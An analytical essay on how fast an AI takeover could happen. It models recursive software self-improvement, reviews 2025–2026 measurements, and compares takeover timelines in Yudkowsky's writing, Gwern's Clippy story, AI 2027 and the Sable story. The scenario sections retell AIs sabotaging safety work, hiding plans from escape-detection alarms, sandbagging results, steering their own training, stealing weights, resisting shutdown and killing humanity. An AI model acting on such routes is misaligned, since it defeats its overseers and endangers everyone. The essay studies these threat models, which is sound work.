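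To double efficiency once, the researchers have to multiply the total effort so far by 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, because the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. When r is 3, for example, each doubling needs 1.26 times as much work as the previous one and has twice the workforce, so it takes 0.63 times as long. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

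The table gives the time for ten doublings of software efficiency, an increase of about a thousand times. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so ten is only a convenient number.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes three months | First doubling needed to fit ten into a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | About 6 years | 7 hours |
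| 1 | The same | 30 months | 17 hours |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months | 27 hours |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 8 months | 2.6 days |

A higher r alone can't reduce the total to a week. Each doubling takes more than half as long as the last, so if the first takes three months, ten take at least about six months. A rise within a week would require an extremely quick first doubling.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of recent progress, including one in which software efficiency triples each year and another in which it grows tenfold, equivalent to doubling every 7.6 and 3.6 months. For the first doubling to take only 2.6 days, research would have to become roughly 40 to 90 times as fast at the moment AI took over the research, before the feedback loop had contributed anything. Whether the rise could happen within days therefore depends mainly on whether Christiano is right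 that the pace would not jump at the handover.

Yudkowsky expects a jump in ability because machines could think much faster than people. He calculates that minds running a million times as fast as ours would experience as much time in 20.9 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. But thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster. If most research computing goes into experiments, researchers this fast will spend nearly all their time waiting for results, unless they can also learn much more from each one.

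In the model, progress can still be very fast in the last week. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes three months, the last three of the ten doublings take about seven days in total and make the software eight times as efficient. But nearly eight months of accelerating progress come first, and anyone measuring that progress would see it.

The formula assumes that r stays constant, that software efficiency never reaches a ceiling, that people and experiments never slow the AI down, and that each improvement reaches the AI researchers at once. These assumptions make the rise look faster than it would probably be. The formula also leaves out things that could speed up the rise, such as new chips arriving during the process. It counts a better AI as a larger number of researchers, and so ignores the possibility that a few very clever researchers achieve more than many less clever ones.

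Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops the assumption that improvements take effect at once. He defines a reproduction number R, which compares how strongly a gain in AI's research ability feeds back into research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, at a rate that can't exceed

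ln(R) / τ

where τ is the time an improvement takes to return as part of a successor system. A small extra gain can therefore grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. If R is 2 and a successor takes three months to develop, the gain can at most double every three months, however many AI researchers are at work. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence in days would need development cycles of hours, or an enormous R.

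### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applied a more detailed version of the model in 2025. They considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They guessed that automated research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time. Even a tenfold acceleration is well short of the 40-fold increase that a rise within a week would need at the start.

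Other researchers have questioned whether the software loop could run so freely on a fixed stock of chips. If AI researchers can't replace experiments, extra researchers soon add little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that learning methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Some improvements may therefore pay off only when there is more computing power to use them with. In an extreme case, capability would equal

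min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A is greater than T, even a brilliant new algorithm adds nothing until more chips arrive.

AI currently does only part of the research, so we can't tell from r alone whether the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the percentage that research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and by the percentage that capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds up without any additional people or chips.

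They estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. On this index the third quantity is about 6.5, so the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a 2026 survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Assuming AI gave them no help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

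The fourfold estimate is probably too high, since the engineers were judging their own work. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would reduce the figure to about 4% a point. Gains on an engineer's own tasks also tend to be larger than the gain for research as a whole, because human labour is only one of the inputs.

The estimate of r could instead be too low. If software efficiency really grows tenfold a year while research inputs still triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to around 7% a point, below the 9% derived from Anthropic's survey. But inputs have probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running its internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That raises the measured growth in inputs and lowers r again. The estimate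 is too uncertain to show whether the loop has reached the threshold, though the paper's best guess is that it hasn't.

Their average also covers a year and a half in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may be worth more per point than earlier ones. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and good decisions matter less if experiments are the bottleneck. On the harder tests of research engineering, models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

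Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad ability. AI may first accelerate at tasks where it can easily check the answers, such as writing faster code or proving theorems, and improve much more slowly at everything else. Such an AI could quickly improve its own training methods without becoming a superintelligence.

A product slightly above the threshold of 1 would make each doubling only a little shorter than the last, so crossing the threshold would not by itself make the rise take days. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing, which combines chips with software, would triple its pace by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, was 8%. Even at triple today's pace, software would still take weeks or months to double.

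### A sudden discovery

These measurements cover the accumulation of many improvements, so they are much weaker evidence about a single discovery that makes training hundreds or thousands of times more effective. The chips to exploit such a discovery would already be in place. On Cannell's lowest estimate, training an AI to human level takes 10^24 operations, which a data centre with 100,000 chips of the 2023 type could do in less than three hours at full speed. On his highest estimate, it would take about twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, but a company with that many chips could still go from finding the method to having the AI within weeks, and possibly within days.

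The human brain is some evidence that a better method exists. Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about ten billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, over a lifetime. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, may have trained on a thousand times as much. The brain therefore learns a great deal from relatively little data. Cannell thinks it does this by using a much larger network, so that the total computing power is about the same. If he is right, copying the brain's method would save data but not computing and would not produce a sudden leap, but if he is wrong, the leap could be very large.

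Cunningham and colleagues mention a similar possibility. An AI that is good only at optimising benchmark scores might discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps adjusting its weights during use. This could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Some of Cannell's commenters, who otherwise expected the rise to take months, also thought researchers should watch for an unexpected algorithm that could speed it up.

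Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely such a discovery is. The smooth record of AI progress counts against it, but that record includes only the methods researchers have already found. If a research loop strengthened slowly, researchers could have months of rising measurements to warn them, but a new algorithm might come without warning. Neither Burtsev's R nor the three quantities that Cunningham and colleagues multiply would have to change before somebody found it.

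## How fast is the takeover in AI 2027 and other recent scenarios?

In 2021 Yudkowsky still expected AI to kill everyone without warning. Christiano had described the fast-takeoff view as one in which economic growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping in between. In comments published with their debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't what he believed. On his "mainline view", "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

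The three seconds cover only the final attack. Yudkowsky gave no figure there for how long the AI would take to become so capable or to prepare. He argued that regulation would keep useful AI from giving any economic warning, and used vaccines as an example. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and the rest of the wait was bureaucracy, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little.

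Yudkowsky also expected no warning because of the AI's incentives. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has good reason to do nothing, because they would catch it. An AI that can hide everything has good reason to act, and it might arrive only two hours later, so a small, smooth gain in ability could lead from inactivity to an attack. This argument holds only if the weaker AI judges its own limits correctly. One that overrates its ability to hide would give people a warning.

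The attack in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" begins like his 2008 example, with an AI ordering biological molecules online and persuading somebody to mix them. The resulting nanomachines build "diamondoid bacteria", artificial microbes that live on sunlight and elements from the air. These might spread around the world on the jet stream, enter people's bloodstreams and wait for a timer to go off. Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and thought losing to one would be at least as deadly as everyone dropping dead "within the same second".

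The timer makes the deaths simultaneous. The microbes must first multiply and drift across every continent, so even this ending needs a hidden buildup of at least days, and Yudkowsky didn't say how long. The essay also didn't repeat the earlier estimate of "weeks or hours" for the rise in ability. According to *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, the essay pointed to AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go in a few days, as a sign that an AI need not learn at a human pace.

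### Gwern's month

The pseudonymous writer Gwern retold the hours-to-days story for trained neural networks in *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a piece of fiction with an extensive bibliography. He wanted to help readers imagine a very fast takeoff "using solely known sorts" of neural network and known effects of making them bigger. He gave no probability for the scenario.

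One evening, a researcher at an invented company, MoogleBook, starts an experiment that trains a population of small AIs called HQU on games, programming, web browsing and many other tasks. The experiment is just small enough to escape an international rule on reporting large training runs, so nobody reviews it. At three in the morning HQU makes an unexpected leap in understanding, which appears in the logs as a small bump. HQU has read an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, and it begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It gives this a probability of about 0.001%, but the reward Clippy would get by seizing control of its own scoring system is so large that even this tiny chance changes HQU's behaviour. Before the researcher wakes up, HQU has broken into a badly written website and copied itself onto the computer that hosts it.

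The AI now has to choose between hiding and hurrying. It reckons that lying low for years or even decades would improve its overall chances if nobody had noticed the escape. But somebody might have noticed, and there is only one copy of it to destroy. It decides to be fast. (In fact nobody had noticed, and Gwern calls this the biggest mistake it would ever make.)

On Friday the AI exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency and steals several hundred million dollars. By Sunday it is spending $50 million an hour on rented chips, and the money can't last much beyond the weekend, so it finds a bug in Linux and spreads to a billion devices. On Monday it distracts security researchers with online quarrels and uses hijacked drones to destroy a government AI that has detected the danger. On Wednesday investigators analyse one of its copies and discover how much computing power it controls. On Thursday governments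 and companies try to shut down parts of the internet, humanity "crashes offline", and a new version, Clippy2, comes online. Clippy2 equals the best human minds at almost everything and beats them at most things. Within a month the AI has what it wants on Earth and has turned its attention to the stars.

In Gwern's calculation, the original run used 4,096 specialised chips for a day, each equal to about eight ordinary devices, or roughly 33,000 device-days in total. If half of the billion devices work on research for a week, they supply 3.5 billion device-days. That is about 100,000 times as much as the original run used, and about a thousand times as much as the largest training run anyone had ever done.

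Clippy's chips are scattered over the ordinary internet, which would slow training enormously, as Cannell pointed out. In the story, exchanging one round of updates takes several hours, and the botnet would normally need far too long to train a model this size. Clippy gets around this by finding a better training method, which Gwern doesn't specify, that fits decades of training into days. The original leap also depends on a lucky choice somewhere in the run, and Gwern lists several things it might have been. The story shows how a takeover could take a month if an AI made a sudden discovery, but it gives no reason to think such a discovery is likely.

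### Automated research in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues, is the best-known scenario of the decade and has a slower takeover. It describes month by month how an invented American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research.

OpenBrain gives its AIs the job of improving AI and supplies the chips, so they improve themselves without breaking out. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain finds better algorithms than it would without AI.

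| Date in the story | Leading AI | Algorithmic progress | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times as fast | Write code well under close management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Nearly match the best research engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Beat the best human coders |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times | Do most of the research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Beat every human at AI research |
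| December 2027 | Agent-5 | No figure | Far outdo the best humans at every mental task |

In AI 2027, the rise from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months, and bottlenecks slow it throughout. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. Research is only four times as fast, because coding is only part of it and extra coders soon add little. In June, the company spends 6% of its computing power on running the copies and 25% on experiments. Its total progress is only about five times the normal rate, because about half of normal progress comes from adding computing power, which is still growing at its usual pace.

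In AI 2027, OpenBrain does not reach the pace of research that a one-week rise to superintelligence would need from the start until September, after six months of acceleration. Superintelligence is then still three months away. The scenario therefore contains an intelligence explosion of the kind Yudkowsky predicted in 2008, but, as Christiano expected, AIs that are mediocre at improving themselves come before AIs that are excellent at it. By July OpenBrain is selling a cheaper version of Agent-3 that is better than its typical employee, and by August the White House is planning for an AI that "goes rogue".

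Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated how long each stage would take people working alone, and then how much AI help would shorten it. In AI 2027, the AIs take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered this very uncertain and thought it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Their range therefore runs from about ten weeks to five years, far longer than hours or days.

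### Two and a half years without control

Agent-4 plots against people, whereas Agent-3 only tells them what they want to hear. Agent-4's training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and honesty only where somebody could check it, so it ends up wanting to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It doesn't need to escape from its data centre, and doesn't try, because OpenBrain is about to have it design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

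The researchers find evidence, though not proof, that Agent-4 is working against them. It does some safety work better when they add random noise to its network, which suggests that it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times* in October 2027, but OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

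The scenario then splits into two endings. In the more hopeful one, the company slows down a little, switches to AIs it can understand better, and manages to make them safe. In the "race" ending, which the team thought more likely, Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November, and by December senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at once, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it keeps giving good advice and taking on more responsibilities. The team deliberately avoided giving it the power to talk anybody into anything, and thought the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

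In AI 2027, December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, but they live for another two and a half years. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's own AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries waive their regulations so that AIs can build factories, which are making a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a jointly designed successor, which shares their goals rather than humanity's. Most diseases now have cures, and people who have lost their jobs receive a generous income. In mid-2030 the successor decides that people are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and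 drones kill the survivors.

The killing is nearly as sudden as in "AGI Ruin", but here it comes long after the takeover. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), an AI safety podcast episode, Lifland said that the AIs are "not in a rush" and want to be almost certain they can survive without people before getting rid of them. The AIs need power stations, chip factories and robots to run both, which even a superintelligence needs time to build. Gwern's Clippy would also have liked more time, but it feared that somebody was already hunting it. The people who could shut Agent-5 down trust it, so it loses little by waiting.

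The three durations in these scenarios come out as follows.

| Scenario | Capability rise | Hidden buildup | Final attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's statements of 2021–2022 | No figure | No figure, but long enough for microbes to spread worldwide | Seconds |
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | About a week | About five days, during the rise | Less than a month |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Nine months | Nearly three years, starting during the rise | Hours for most people |

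The nearly three years run from September 2027, when Agent-4 is already working against the company, to the attack. The takeover is only partly hidden, since everybody can see the robots and factories and the AIs conceal only their goals. A warning could have made a difference for a much shorter time than the table suggests, because only about three months separate the first serious evidence against Agent-4 from the last month of human control.

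In *AI 2027* and similar scenarios, an AI prepares for a takeover by spending months doing a company's research while secretly shaping the next AI. The seed AIs of the 2000s had no research budget or thousands of copies to work for them, and they rewrote themselves too quickly to need either. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, prepares outside its company instead.

### How seriously to take the dates

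Unlike Gwern, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had "predictive accuracy" as their goal, and they called the scenario their best guess. They prepared it using about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments, companies and AIs, and comments from more than a hundred readers. They wrote the race ending first, by working out what would happen next from each point, and say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome.

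The AI 2027 team didn't claim that events would follow the plot. Lifland told Filan that they tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as when superhuman AI arrives and whether it is misaligned, and then filled in details that were individually improbable. He recalled putting the chance that AIs would end up with the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also pointed out that a story made only of the most likely event in each month would be too uneventful. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any one month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such event in the thirty months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is about 60%.

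The year in the title of AI 2027 is weaker evidence of the team's beliefs than it seems. It was near Kokotajlo's median forecast, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, when the team began writing in 2024, but his median had moved later by publication. In April 2025 the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI, though they thought it would more likely than not take longer. Lifland said that making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant redoing a large part of the story, so they made few changes when their detailed forecasts were ready. Those forecasts therefore mostly explain a timetable the team had already written.

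*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, compared the scenario with the first year of real events. It found that the things it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the scenario's descriptions of what AI would be like had held up. If everything takes about 1.5 times as long as predicted, a takeoff that was due to begin 21 months after publication and last a year would instead begin after about 32 months and last a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

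The 65% depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The length of coding task that AI could reliably complete was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their 2025 model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained a mistake. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

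The most important result for the speed of a takeover is how much AI has accelerated research, and this was behind schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and by the end of that year it had only reached about the level they had originally estimated for the start. The leading American companies were also closer together than they had predicted, at most two months apart instead of three to nine. A company with such a small lead has even less time than OpenBrain had to stop and investigate its equivalent of Agent-4.

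The grading doesn't test the later part of the story, because it covers products, money and computing power in 2025, before the scenario's AIs are capable of plotting anything. It does include the two forecasters' timelines as of ten months after publication. Kokotajlo's median was that AI would fully automate coding in 2029 and reach superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's median for automated coding was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. Both had moved the start of the rise to superintelligence by years, but they still expected it to take a year or two once it began.

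### Other scenarios of 2025 and 2026

Two months before *AI 2027* appeared, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years". His story also takes place largely inside an invented company, where an AI called U3 does more and more of the research that improves it. The staff become unable to read its thoughts, and it secretly works against them while they continue to rely on it. It eventually engineers a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons that leave few survivors. Clymer called the story his worst nightmare, not a prediction, and did not expect AI to progress so quickly, so it is better evidence of what he thought possible than of how long he thought a takeover would take.

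The scenarios discussed so far have one AI, or in *AI 2027* two that soon make a deal. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) considers several rivals, beginning with a four-way race in the first months of 2027. The number of rivals affects the timetable. Agent-5 can wait until 2030 partly because the only other AI that understands what it is doing prefers a deal to a fight. An AI that expected a competitor to overtake or expose it would have a reason to act sooner, as Clippy did when it thought people might be tracking it.

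## How fast is the takeover in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, and what did its authors soften?

Fear of competitors also drives the plot of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In chapters 7 to 9, an AI called Sable takes over the world in about three years, and it spends part of the first year trying to stop anyone else from building a better AI. The story begins as quickly as any from the 2000s, because Sable becomes dangerous in a single night. It also ends quickly, with a leap to superintelligence and a week of experiments on molecular machines. Almost all of the three years passes between these two events.

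### The first night

Sable belongs to an invented company called Galvanic. It remembers what it learns, much as a person does, and reasons mostly in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of English. It also performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law".

Galvanic tests Sable by running it on 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of the changes the video channel made when it retold the story, includes passages of the book in which each chip produces a hundred vectors a second. That comes to about 1.15 trillion vectors over the night. A person who thought one word per vector, at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, would need about 16,000 years to think as much, which is longer than recorded history. (Yudkowsky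 and Soares round the total to a trillion and get 14,000 years.)

Galvanic has asked Sable to solve difficult mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Yudkowsky and Soares, Sable gives about 13,000 of its parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to learn things and improve how it thinks. If each chip carries one line of thought, the mathematics gets 6.5% of the chips that night. After an hour Sable's thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's alarms for detecting escape plans no longer work reliably. Sable solves a few of the problems in a way that will make the next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep, and it withholds a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to avoid attention. The engineers are pleased with the results in the morning and train Sable on them. Within days, Galvanic's customers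 are running it.

### From the theft to the plague

The later dates also come from the study guide. Once customers start running Sable on their own networks, the copies recognise one another and begin to cooperate. They steal Sable's weights from Galvanic. The file is eight terabytes, which a one-gigabit office connection could transfer in about eighteen hours. Sable then obtains 2,000 chips through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted server time, and runs an unmonitored copy of itself there.

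Two thousand chips are a hundredth of what Sable had on the first night. At the same speed per chip, the central copy would need 67 days to do as much thinking as Sable did in those sixteen hours. If the parallel scaling law holds, the copy is probably also less clever than Sable was that night. Sable is therefore much slower after it escapes, which partly explains why the next stage takes months.

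Sable tries to improve itself and finds that it can't do so safely, so it turns to Sable-mini, the smaller version that Galvanic is about to release. It breaks into the company and replaces Sable-mini's weights with ones of its own design. Over the next two months the Sable-mini copies do freelance work, swindle people, befriend the lonely, and influence lobbyists. Sable uses a human intermediary to have advanced robots installed in a remote barn, and looks for ways into biological laboratories.

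Three months after that, Sable focuses mainly on other companies' AIs. It ruins their training runs, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chips. It can't reach some military laboratories because their computers aren't connected to outside networks. To deal with those, it has to weaken human control, but it still needs people to run the power stations and data centres.

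Sable's solution is a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes twelve kinds of cancer about a month later. Existing drugs are scarce and work on only eight of the twelve. Sable-mini can propose a cure for a patient after working on their genome for an hour, so people devote every available chip in the world to running it, which lets Sable choose whom to save. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 story had to break into other people's computers, but people give Sable theirs willingly.

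Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. AI researchers died in especially large numbers, because many of them were at a conference in San Francisco when the virus began to spread. So many workers have died that nobody resists automation any more. A year later the cancers return, and factories begin building humanoid robots to replace the dying. After another year the narrator addresses the reader, whose AI doctor has just told them they have cancer.

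The stated intervals of two months, three months, six months and two years add up to thirty-five months. The study guide puts Sable's next breakthrough three years after it left the laboratory, which leaves only about a month for the undated events: the theft, the replacement of Sable-mini, the sabotage of rivals and the design of the virus. The three years are probably a round number, but the sequence is consistent.

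By then Sable has worked out how its own mind operates. It writes a better version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences, uses the extra intelligence to do so again, and "rapidly" becomes a superintelligence. The guide gives no figure for how long this takes. About a week of experiments then produces "neo-ribosomes", which resemble the ribosomes that make proteins in living cells but can build with much stronger materials. The machines that follow can copy themselves as often as once an hour. At that rate, a trillionth of a gram of machinery would double a hundred times in just over four days and grow to more than a trillion tonnes. Waste heat soon becomes the main limit on growth, and the superintelligence lets the oceans boil to carry it away. Anyone who survives that dies when solar collectors destroy the crops or block out the sun.

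### Why Sable waits

The seed AIs imagined in the 2000s could improve themselves by editing their own code. Most of Sable's intelligence is in eight terabytes of numbers that no programmer wrote, and it has no safe way to change them. It could train itself by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting those numbers, but training might change its goals as well as its abilities, and the more capable Sable would then no longer pursue the present one's goals. It could also redesign itself by hand, but it isn't yet intelligent enough to understand its own workings. Human researchers have much the same problem, since they can make a more capable AI without knowing how to give it the goals they intend.

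Sable does rely on gradient descent after the first night, when it wants Galvanic's training to reinforce certain thoughts. This isn't quite a contradiction, because strengthening a thought it already has is a smaller change than acquiring new general abilities. The distinction is subtle, though, and AI in Context's video drops it by having Sable fine-tune its own weights.

In the book, Sable gains some new ability without risking its goals by building versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field. These are, in the book's word, "lobotomized" so that they follow orders and are never in a position to replace Sable. One of them, which specialises in biomedicine, designs the virus.

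Outside fiction, Salib (2026) defends the general idea in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that the familiar reasons for people to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI considering making one, even if the new system would be an improved version of itself. He therefore expects AIs that could improve themselves to avoid doing so, unless they lack the other abilities needed to see the danger or have solved the problem of controlling a successor's goals and can go ahead without risk. Sable fits this account well, since it holds back for three years and improves itself as soon as it has solved the problem.

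This reasoning doesn't imply three years in particular. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 must also make sure that its successor shares its goals, and this takes only about two months. Agent-4 has a whole company's chips and is better at AI research than any human, whereas Sable starts with a small stolen cluster. An AI might also accept some risk to its goals if waiting meant losing to a rival, but Sable sabotages its rivals instead.

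The delay also depends on what Galvanic does. Sable's fear for its goals keeps it from improving itself on its own initiative, but that fear wouldn't necessarily stop a company from training a stronger successor or telling Sable to design one. In *AI 2027*, that is the AI company's whole plan. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how their story could have gone the same way.

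### A slower story or a slower forecast?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if Galvanic had told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, Sable might easily have become superintelligent. They call this "entirely plausible" and say the plot could then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the contents of chapter 9. They slowed the story down because readers would have found a faster one less plausible, even though real events often come in bursts. Their example is 6 August 1945, when the world learned that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. They also wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

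This jump would remove nearly all of the three years, leaving an order from the company, a quick climb to superintelligence and a week of work on molecular machines. That is very close to what Yudkowsky described in 2008. The authors consider both the slow story and the fast one real possibilities, and they chose the slow one mainly for its effect on readers.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, adds another reason. Clara Collier had criticized the book for relying on an intelligence explosion without defending that premise. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms (2025) replied that the story deliberately uses an AI that can't improve itself much until it has already won. He says the authors wanted to show that their argument works without an intelligence explosion, though he reports that he and Yudkowsky both think one is "at least somewhat likely". Harms didn't write the book, but he works with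 its authors, and his explanation is compatible with theirs. If he is right, the three years are little evidence of when the authors expect an AI to start improving itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares set the story in the near future because a later setting would have needed more invented details, as they explain in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also sketch other ways such a story could begin. In one, language models stop improving for years, people decide the boom is over, and researchers find the missing idea only in the following decade. In another, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy and people patch its faults as they go, until one ordinary day the AIs are strong enough to push humanity aside if they act together.

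That last opening differs from what Yudkowsky expected in 2008, when he thought programmers were unlikely to get an AI smoothly up to human level and slightly beyond without an intelligence explosion following. Sable can prove theorems that no mathematician has proved, yet it goes three years without such an explosion. Yudkowsky's early account assumed that a program that understood AI theory could redesign itself, so it did not allow for a brilliant AI that cannot read its own mind. Trained networks gave Yudkowsky and Soares a reason to slow the story down, and they also present it as a plausible course of events.

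Their view of how much speed matters has changed less. Yudkowsky had already said in December 2008 that his core argument would hold if the rise took two years. Soares, his co-author on the book, may never have been as confident of a very fast rise as Yudkowsky was, so any small shift in wording between 2008 and 2025 could come from the change of authorship.

### What became of the claims of 2008

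Yudkowsky and Soares no longer forecast that an AI will rise to superintelligence within hours or weeks, though they still consider it quite likely. In the supplement's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they describe an AI that learns to improve itself and becomes superintelligent "with unprecedented speed", and they call this "decently likely". In 2008 Yudkowsky said that a rise on a timescale of weeks or hours was "likely". The newer wording is a little weaker and much less exact, because a rise that took six months would also be unprecedented. In 2023 Cannell was still arguing, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, against a climb "in a matter of only days or hours". The takeover in the book's story doesn't include such a climb, but chapter 9 then describes one that may well be as fast.

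The authors softened their claim about self-improvement the most. In the older stories the AI becomes powerful by improving itself, and everything else follows from that. Sable takes over by theft, fraud, sabotage and a plague. As Harms puts it, the plot contains nothing "like an intelligence explosion until after the AI has full control of the planet". The authors still consider self-improvement possible, but as one route among several. The page on thresholds lists AIs that build smarter AIs alongside better long-term memory and continuous learning, and any of these might turn out to be the missing piece.

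The night of the test run is a partial exception. During those sixteen hours, Sable improves its methods of thinking, which is how it gets past Galvanic's alarms. It does so by learning a better way to use the abilities it already has, much as a person might take up a new way of working, and not by editing its own source code as a seed AI does.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a single project will be far ahead, though they say their argument doesn't depend on this. In the book's supplement, under *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they point to AlphaGo and ChatGPT, each of which was practically alone in its class when it came out. They expect that AI will have to cross some boundary like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and that one system will cross it first. They also write, "Our argument doesn't require that there be a qualitative gap", and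 say that a story about many AIs would have been harder to write because it would need to cover their factions and internal politics. The book does mention thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day, and elsewhere in the supplement they say that whether a single AI will dominate is a hard call. Harms nonetheless believes that Yudkowsky's default expectation is that one AI will seize everything.

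ChatGPT is a weaker example than it looks, because other companies soon caught up, as the authors acknowledge. A short lead would be decisive only if something irreversible happened during it. *AI 2027*'s authors found the leading American companies close together at the end of 2025. Sable's story also suggests a small lead, because an AI far ahead of its competitors would have little need to sabotage them. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected the leading AI to outgrow everyone else so fast that rivals would hardly matter.

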